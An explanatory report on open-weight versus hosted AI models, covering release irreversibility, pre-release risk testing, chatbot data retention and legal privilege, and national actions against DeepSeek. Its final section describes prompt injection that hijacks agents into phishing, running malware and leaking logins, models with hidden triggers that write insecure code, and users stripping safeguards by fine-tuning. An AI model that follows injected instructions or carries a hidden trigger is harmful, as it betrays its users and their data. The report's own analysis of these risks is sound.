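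The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that removing a model from the main hosting sites stops many casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer that keeps weights private can publish them later, but can't make them private again after that. This gives an unsure developer a reason to wait, though waiting also keeps the model from everybody who would have used it well.

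The developer also can't see who runs its model locally or what they do with it, whereas the provider of a hosted service can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. The French hospital would choose a local model to keep its patients' notes private, but the same privacy would protect a fraudster. One installation can therefore be called both "closed" and "open". Under the Kansas order, gpt-oss-120b on a law firm's own secure server would count as a "closed AI Tool", while a safety researcher would call the model "open" because OpenAI can't see or stop what people do with it.

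Finally, users can alter the model. Anyone with the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and ordinary adaptation sometimes weakens them by accident. Most reasons for altering a model are harmless, such as teaching it to write letters in a hospital's style. But the developer's safety tests cover only the version it released, and after a few months people may be using thousands of modified versions. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. Bengio and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be responsible for the harm when somebody modifies a model and misuses it.

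Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced groups could repurpose the largest models for harm, because these models need expensive computers. The expense only partly limits the danger, because one such group can share its altered version with everyone else.

### What outsiders gain

Someone with access only to a hosted service can send prompts and read the answers. With the weights, a researcher can also record what happens inside the model as it computes an answer, then change one part and see how that affects the answer. Much of interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, depends on this. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best. Outsiders can also look for biases and check the developer's claims, although they may miss what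 matters.

Access to weights also makes results easier to reproduce, although weights alone aren't enough to repeat the training. A provider can change or retire a hosted model, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a year later may be testing a different model. A downloaded file stays the same. Irreversible release is an advantage here, because a developer can't withdraw a model that has embarrassed it.

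Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Open weights help competition because a university or small company that could never pay this can adapt a finished model to a minority language or to medical notes. The university or company still depends on somebody else to train the next model, as Widder and his co-authors objected, but it doesn't depend on one supplier's prices or priorities.

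People can also use the model without sending data to a provider, even offline. This helps hospitals and law firms, as well as security teams. A team investigating a break-in can examine the evidence on its own machines, and no outside company can cut off its access to the model halfway through.

Tse and colleagues give the fullest list of these benefits. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. The company has an interest in promoting the benefits, but Bengio and colleagues name most of them too, and think they may outweigh the added risk of publishing a model that isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The disagreement is mostly about more capable models.

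### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts developers' release options into six levels, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman works for Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. The last column below shows whether a developer can recall the weights at each level.

| Solaiman's level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw access? |
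|---|---|---|---|
| "Fully closed" | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | There is none to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 | Until it publishes the weights |
| Hosted | Answers through an app or website | Midjourney's image generator | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Answers to requests from other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
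| Downloadable | The weights | DeepSeek's R1 | No |
| "Fully open" | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API changes how it behaves, but the developer keeps the weights, can inspect the examples and can end the arrangement. Solaiman counts this as a form of API access, while Bengio and colleagues give it a level of its own. A developer can also offer one model at two levels. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), customers of Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, can fine-tune its Inkling model on the company's service, and anyone can download the full weights. A customer banned from the service could therefore still download Inkling.

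The gradient is a better description than a choice between "open" and "closed", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers for open-weight release. But some steps are much harder to reverse than others. A developer that moves from an app to an API, or adds fine-tuning, can withdraw that access the next day, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Safety researchers who speak of only two kinds of model leave out a lot of detail, but they draw the line at the step that matters most for their purpose.

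It is hard to find a middle ground between withholding a model's weights and releasing them permanently. A developer can restrict downloads to approved researchers, but Solaiman warns that they may pass the weights on and that the developer can't fully monitor this. Casper and colleagues discuss running part of the model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so that the developer could later withdraw its part. But the constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily a user could reconstruct the missing part.

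A staged release moves a model along the gradient over time. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms in the meantime. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

Several developers took this route in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, British and American government testers examined its hacking skills, which the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found to be significantly below those of the newest leading models. In August, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened its API more widely, and published the weights after finishing its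 safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab held back the weights of a smaller Inkling model until it had finished testing. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods but accepts that release is irreversible.

Staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test, but Solaiman thought substantial research on a system's effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A developer that has already announced a release date for its weights will also find it awkward to cancel.

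### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Developers often test the model they are about to publish, but other people may soon be using an altered version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable adversary could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with OpenAI's closed-weight model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

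Overall, the altered model scored below o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it thinks a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. On biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the release.

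The study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because the researchers gave those models no extra training. This makes the small lead more reassuring, but the comparison with closed-weight models is less reassuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed-weight model on a measure of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and argues that such narrow gaps make release decisions harder. If OpenAI misjudged so small a margin, it could withdraw a hosted model but could not recall released weights.

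The result also depends on the methods available in 2025, so OpenAI would have reason to repeat the test when methods improve, as the CNIL advises for tests of anonymity. But if a later test of gpt-oss gave a worse result, OpenAI could do little except warn people.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A safeguard that survives release would be much more useful than one that users can switch off. The most promising evidence for one comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute. They tried to keep a model from ever learning certain facts. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. Some models learned from the full data, and others from data without documents on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. A keyword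 list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small AI model then reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The filtering still made the material hard to teach, and its effect lasted more than ten times longer than that of existing safeguards that developers add after training.

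The study has important limits. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the questions tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. A filtered model could still use the missing facts if somebody supplied them with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

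OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. The two findings are compatible, because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their filter rejected, including many harmless ones. Casper and colleagues think that success may depend on such details, which developers rarely publish.

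Other approaches are at an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine selected capabilities to one part of a model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the release. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### What developers report, and how much time there is

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems, from filtering data in many languages to tracing modified models. They also read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six sets of documentation mentioned selecting training data for safety, only gpt-oss's reported tests of what happens when somebody alters the model, and none mentioned staged release. Developers may take precautions without reporting them, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The figures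 date from October 2025, before the staged releases of summer 2026.

Tracing models after release is still difficult. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which would help where the CNIL's tool finds no public information. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of models on a site like Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

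Open-weight models are catching up. Bengio and colleagues put the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed-weight models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed-weight models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When a hosted model shows a dangerous new skill, this delay gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses that the skill can exploit. Once an open-weight model has the same skill, no provider can cut off an attacker who uses it.

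### Laboratories that keep their methods secret

Researchers sometimes call a whole laboratory "closed" because it doesn't publish how it trains its models. Solaiman wrote that large companies had moved towards "closedness", and that a developer may withhold a model's technical paper and training code to protect its commercial position or to prevent misuse. Thinking Machines Lab complains on its website that knowledge of how developers train advanced models is concentrated in the top laboratories, and that this limits public debate.

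Its own Inkling shows that a laboratory can publish weights and still keep much of this knowledge to itself. In Willison (2026), *Inkling*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison noted that the weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but that the model's documentation was unusually short and had "almost nothing of interest" on the training data. The EU may be able to ask for more information. Inkling uses 41 billion weights at a time and learned from 45 trillion tokens, so by the earlier arithmetic its training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and withdraws the open-source exemption.

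Casper and colleagues want developers to publish their methods and evaluations as well as their weights, because others need to examine a safeguard to improve it. But safety researchers make exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the filtered training data as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, described their methods only in outline, and never released that version's weights.

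## Does typing something into a public chatbot publish it?

The judges in *Munir* wrote that a client letter pasted into ChatGPT is "on the internet in the public domain". That description fits a model's published weights, which anyone can find and copy and nobody can recall. Whether it fits the letter depends on what OpenAI does with a customer's text, and Fields points out that the tribunal heard no evidence about that.

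### What can happen to the text

The tribunal's phrase conflates five events. The provider receives the text, and may then keep it, let a person read it, train a model on it, or disclose it to someone else. Only disclosure comes close to publication, and how close depends on who gets the text.

The provider of any hosted service must receive a prompt in order to answer it. This is true of Microsoft Copilot, which the tribunal recommended, as well as ChatGPT.

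Retention is nearly as common, and it applies to business customers too. OpenAI says that it does not train on ChatGPT Business and Enterprise customers' content by default, but that chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them. An Enterprise customer can set a limit of 90 days or more. OpenAI may keep a consumer's temporary chat for up to 30 days, so that chat can be deleted well before an enterprise chat that nobody deletes. The main exception is "zero data retention", an arrangement for some API customers under which OpenAI never logs prompts or answers, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

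A human reviewer could read any particular chat, but probably won't. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these reasons. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts ChatGPT's users at 800 million a week, so reviewers can read only a tiny share of what users write. They presumably don't pick chats at random, though, and a criminal solicitor's account of a stabbing seems more likely to prompt an abuse check than a letter about a garden fence.

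Most consumer chatbot services train on users' inputs by default. But a letter would reach a stranger this way only if the model memorised it and the stranger prompted the model to repeat it. That is unlikely for a letter that one adviser pastes once, unless the client's circumstances are unusual enough to stand out.

OpenAI discloses users' content to very different recipients. It routinely shares content with service providers, which it binds to confidentiality, and it also responds to government demands. From July to December 2025, it received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. That is a very small number for a service of this size, but it is little reassurance to someone already under investigation. In *Heppner*, prosecutors did not need to ask the provider because agents found the chatbot documents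 at the defendant's home.

### What the terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default and to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. They typically left enterprise customers' data out of training.

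Google was unusually frank about human review, telling Gemini users not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

Most of these policies date from May 2025, and such terms change quickly, so the dates in the table matter. Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had opted in, but announced in August 2025 that users would have to opt out instead. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, has captured 20 versions of OpenAI's US privacy policy.

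| Service | Date of terms | Trains on inputs? | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Late 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | 2026 | No, unless the customer opts in | Until somebody deletes them; Enterprise customers can set a limit |
| Claude, personal plans | Late 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
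| Gemini, personal accounts | May 2025 | Yes | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Copilot, personal accounts | May 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | For a limited period |
| Copilot Chat, work accounts | Late 2026 | No | For a period the employer sets |

*AI privacy and safety*, a guide for company founders from eChai Ventures, says that the contracts for Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and Gemini for Workspace rule out training on customers' data. Such a guide is only a starting point, and a law firm would want to see both that promise and the retention period in its own contract.

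The Copilot rows show why it is risky to recommend a brand, as the tribunal did. In May 2025 Microsoft's terms allowed it to train on text typed into consumer Copilot but not on the contents of uploaded files, so a solicitor with a personal account would have exposed a client's letter to training by pasting it, but not by attaching it. Microsoft has since ruled out training its foundation models on either, but the solicitor still has no enterprise contract, and their firm has no control over how long Microsoft keeps the letter.

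### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI could therefore no longer keep its promise to erase a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, and OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with zero data retention. Team was a business plan, and OpenAI did not train on its chats by default but still kept the chats its customers deleted, so a small firm could not assume from the training policy that its deleted chats were gone.

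The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organisations, wherever the users were. OpenAI could therefore have held a British solicitor's deleted chats for some months before the order ended its duty to keep them.

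According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the news organisations also asked to read 120 million of the logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the chats that matched certain search terms. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, noting that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

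OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, and left out business and API customers. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, so the 20 million in the sample were at most about one in a thousand. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Other chatbot companies face similar demands. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in separate litigation.

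Only the news organisations' outside lawyers and technical consultants had access to the 20 million chats, and they had to follow a protective order. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they also allege OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that it was unusable. Heavy redaction would protect users, but a person with a distinctive story can sometimes be identified even after names are removed.

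This lawsuit is strong evidence against the tribunal's premise. If typing into ChatGPT put text on the internet, the news organisations could have looked up the chats. Instead they spent months in court to get a small, redacted sample. But the lawsuit also shows that a court can override a provider's promise to delete, and that lawyers with no connection to the user may then read the chat.

### Chats that search engines found

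Some chats did become public. ChatGPT has a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address. In 2025 the sharing window also had a box, unticked by default, labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A line underneath explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thought it understandable that people misread this, because hardly anyone who sends a chat to a friend also wants it in Google.

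OpenAI removed the option after extremely private conversations appeared in search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 of them, while *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number at almost 100,000. The smaller number may be an early count.

The same thing happened to Claude in July 2026. Reddit users found a Google search that listed many shared conversations, some of which reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Only chats that users had shared appeared. Anthropic said that search engines can find a shared link only after somebody posts it where they can reach it, such as on a discussion forum. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) also found documents made with Claude, including plans for a clinical trial.

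Removing the results from Google did not take down the pages. Nolan found that many of the Claude links still worked for anyone who had them. According to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, a researcher also found copies of shared chats from several services on the Internet Archive, which stores old web pages.

These chats can fairly be described as "on the internet in the public domain", but they are there because somebody pressed share. Pasting a draft email into ChatGPT, as Tahir Mohammed did, creates no public link. A trainee who sends a colleague a public link to a chat about a client creates a page that anyone with the address can read, even if the trainee switched off training beforehand. A firm worried about publication would do better to forbid public links than to ask whether a tool is "open source".

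### Contract and architecture

Fields argues that confidentiality depends more on an AI tool's contract than on its architecture. He rejects the popular defence that uploading a document discloses nothing because the tool turns it into vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody can read. He cites researchers at Cornell who have recovered names, dates and financial details from the vectors of corporate emails and medical records, most recently without access to the model that produced them. He also rejects another popular defence, that a document gets lost among billions of others during training, because the provider already has the document by then.

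In his view, whether giving a provider a document counts as disclosure in the relevant sense depends on the provider's terms. It does not if the provider processes the document under a binding duty of confidentiality, but it does if the provider reserves the right to reuse the document or pass it on. He suggests that lawyers check, for any tool, whether the provider may let a human see their data.

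This explains the difference between tiers well, since both often run the same model and differ only in what the provider promises. Some American judges now reason similarly. In *Morgan*, the court barred parties from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the tool's terms prohibited training on it, restricted disclosure to third parties and allowed deletion on request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026).

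The point about vectors matters less than Fields thinks. Chatbot providers generally keep conversations as readable text because they need it to show users their chat history. A thief or a newspaper's lawyer who obtains that text doesn't need to reconstruct it from vectors. Recovering text from vectors matters mainly for tools that build a searchable index of a firm's documents, and only if someone obtains the index without the documents.

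Fields also reports that the recovered text leaked information in over 80% of cases in some tests. But a case counted as a leak if another model judged that the text revealed any information from the original, which is a much weaker standard than recovering a usable letter. The research also doesn't distinguish consumer tools from enterprise ones. Fields writes that a "closed" deployment leaves such an attack with nothing to use, but concedes that a thief could break in and steal the vectors.

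The chat-log order is a harder test for Fields's main argument because it overrode the promise of deletion in OpenAI's terms. Customers with zero data retention were safe because OpenAI had stored nothing. The way the system worked protected them, although a contract had required it to work that way. A firm that runs a local model doesn't need a confidentiality agreement with a provider, because no provider has the text. Fields is right about hosted services that keep what they receive, which include nearly all the tools lawyers use, but the architecture determines whether a provider has any text for a contract to protect.

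### Waiver at the moment of upload

Even if all this is true, privilege could still be lost as soon as a document is uploaded, and the law firm Goodwin takes roughly this view. On this view, the document loses its confidentiality at once because people typically upload to public tools on terms that let the provider use the material. Marking the document "privileged and confidential" beforehand would not prevent the loss, and deleting the chat afterwards would not reverse it. Goodwin adds that the waiver might extend to related documents that the client never uploaded.

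This argument is better than the tribunal's because it doesn't depend on the document being on the internet. It depends on what the provider is free to do with the text, as does Osborne Clarke's comparison with patent law. A provider's receipt of a document can't be enough to destroy privilege, or using Copilot or any cloud storage service would destroy it too. Consumer ChatGPT is a borderline case. OpenAI may train on the text, but it promises not to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers, and it requires its contractors to keep information confidential. The case for automatic waiver looks weaker still if the user has opted out of training.

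On a panel with Sir Colin Birss, the lawyer Colin Passmore KC compared text in a public chatbot with hacked privileged documents that are online but that hardly anyone could find in practice. Hogan Lovells found this "technically interesting" but no substitute for keeping client documents out of public tools. That advice is sensible while the law is unsettled, because a lawyer who relies on Passmore's argument puts the client's privilege at risk.

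### The mistake about open-weight models

The public can download the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but nothing that a law firm types into a copy on its own server is added to the published file. A lawyer who has read in the *Munir* headnote that "open-source" AI tools put documents on the internet might refuse to run the model this way and send the documents to a hosted enterprise service instead. The provider would then receive, and probably keep, text that could have stayed on the firm's server.

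No published ruling appears to contain this mistake so far. The other two errors have already happened. The tribunal recommended Copilot without saying which version, and Fields assumed that because Copilot's enterprise tier does not train on users' inputs, it does not retain them either.

Even if a firm runs the model locally, the other side in a lawsuit could still ask for any log of the chats kept on the firm's server. Osborne Clarke expects English courts to treat prompts and answers as "documents", which parties may have to disclose in civil litigation unless they are privileged.

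## Banning an app and banning a model

"DeepSeek" is the name of a company, a phone app, the hosted service behind the app, and a family of models whose weights anyone can download. An authority can get the app removed from a store while the service continues on its website, or stop the service while every downloaded copy of the weights keeps working. Italy's block on DeepSeek therefore does not imply that an Italian firm may no longer run R1 on its own server, just as *Munir* is not a reason to avoid running gpt-oss locally.

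### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek how they handled personal data. They answered the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in.

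The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), therefore went beyond the app. It required the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The Garante found that DeepSeek had not properly answered its questions, offered a privacy policy only in English, gave no clear legal basis for each use of data, had no representative in the EU, and stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

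The order does not apply to a local copy of the weights. It binds only the two companies and covers only what they do with people's data, and they receive none when a law firm in Milan runs R1 on its own server. This is true even if "software" includes the weights in the Garante's description of the service as running through "app, website, software and related services".

The Garante also did not decide whether DeepSeek had trained R1 lawfully, which the French hospital would need to check before running the weights. It opened a wider investigation the same day, so it could still take up that question later.

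Descriptions of the order were less precise than the order itself. The Garante announced in the heading of its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it "blocks DeepSeek". D'Ottavio's law-firm note, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, uses "DeepSeek" for the chatbot service and in the next sentence calls it an open-source large language model. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* describes an investigation of the "AI model" that led to a temporary ban. A compliance officer who relied on either note could forbid a local copy of R1 even though the order does not.

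### South Korea, Berlin and government devices

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission first acted against the app, which DeepSeek agreed in February 2025 to withdraw from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The Commission said the suspension "restricts new app downloads from the app market", as quoted in SC Media's *Privacy concerns prompt South Korean suspension of DeepSeek*. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek on a personal computer, so the measure did not even cover the whole hosted service.

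While the DeepSeek app was suspended, the Commission's chair said that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", though agencies should watch for security problems. Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"*, which reports the remark, gives DeepSeek's model as an example of an open-source model.

The Commission's findings followed in April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of the four, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the full text of prompts. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface, but the Commission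 saw no need to send whole prompts for that. DeepSeek had also trained on users' inputs without letting them opt out.

DeepSeek added an opt-out in March and stopped sending prompts to the cloud company on 10 April. The Commission recommended that it delete the prompts it had already sent and establish a legal basis for future transfers. Such recommendations become enforceable only if the company accepts them. Downloads resumed on 28 April, before the Commission could verify the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. These findings concern what DeepSeek did with text that people sent to it, so they don't apply to a copy of the model that sends no text to DeepSeek.

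On 27 June 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as "illegal content". Her ground, the transfer of personal data to China, was narrower than Italy's. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so companies need additional safeguards to transfer personal data there, and DeepSeek had not convinced her that it had any. In May she had asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app, stop the transfers or make them lawful, and it had done none of these.

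Kamp filed her notice under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform then decides what to do, so the notice did not itself block anything. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this could make Apple and Google "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes. That is a reasonable criticism of the procedure, but Kamp was precise about what she reported. Her argument would not apply to a German developer's app that ran R1 on servers in Frankfurt and sent nothing to China.

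In the United States, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state-owned devices in early 2025, and members of the House of Representatives proposed a similar federal ban. These rules protect official data and apply only to government-owned devices, so they don't bind private companies. Whether they cover the model's weights depends on whether they name an app, a service or a model. If a rule bans only the app, an official could still run a small version of R1 offline on a government laptop. If a rule bans "DeepSeek" without saying which of these it means, the IT department has to guess and will probably block everything with that name.

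### The House investigation

In April 2026 two Republican House committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating American companies that build products on Chinese models. The announcement from the House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), covered "low-cost, open-weight, and API-accessible systems", grouping downloadable files with hosted services. Garbarino warned of "exposed data, compromised systems, and long-term dependence", according to New Kerala's *US Probes Chinese AI Firms Over National Security and Data Risks*. The risk of exposed data depends heavily on who runs the model, while the risks of compromised systems and long-term dependence depend on it much less.

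The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report, published with the China committee on 20 November, is more careful and mostly concerns open-weight models. Its examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

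Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Their use of the models is hard to measure because a free download leaves no record of payment. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it.

Some of the report's other complaints have little to do with what happens on Airbnb's servers. The chairmen, citing federal investigations, say Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from leading American models and train their own models on them. If so, the American developers have a serious grievance, but the resulting weights are no more likely to leak a guest's address. The committees also found that a Chinese military project wanted models from four developers for a network cut off from the internet. That is evidence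 that the weights are useful without the connection to the developer that Airbnb's guests would need to worry about.

### Risks that remain in a local copy

A firm can use a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service, on a local copy, or through an American cloud company that hosts it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud companies' data centres are helping Chinese models spread. The table compares the three routes.

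| Question | DeepSeek's own service | An American cloud company | The firm's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does DeepSeek receive the inputs? | Yes | No, unless the host passes them on | No |
| Does any outside company receive them? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can DeepSeek cut off the firm's access? | Yes | No, though the host can | No |
| Can the training have left a political slant or a hidden flaw? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

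A weights file can't send data to Beijing by itself. That takes software, so a local copy keeps data inside the firm only if the firm can trust its inference code and limits what the model can do. Those limits matter most for agents, which can read email, open web pages and run programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page in the hope that an agent will follow them instead of its user's.

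In 2025 tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agents built on R1-0528, an updated version of R1, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow such malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A firm could therefore run DeepSeek's weights on its own server, send DeepSeek no data, and still have its passwords stolen by a criminal. The tests covered models that are now old, and CAISI belongs to a government that promotes American AI, so a buyer should test the current version. But any model that follows such instructions poses this risk, whichever country it comes from.

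Hidden behaviour is harder to test for. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation appears, and a buyer who never tried that trigger would not discover the behaviour. The House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The cause could be sabotage, but training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it worse at unrelated work whenever they come up. Either way, the customer gets insecure code, and keeping the model off the internet does not fix that.

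Censorship also remains in a model after it is downloaded. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes Chinese models that refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or answer them in the government's terms. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested.

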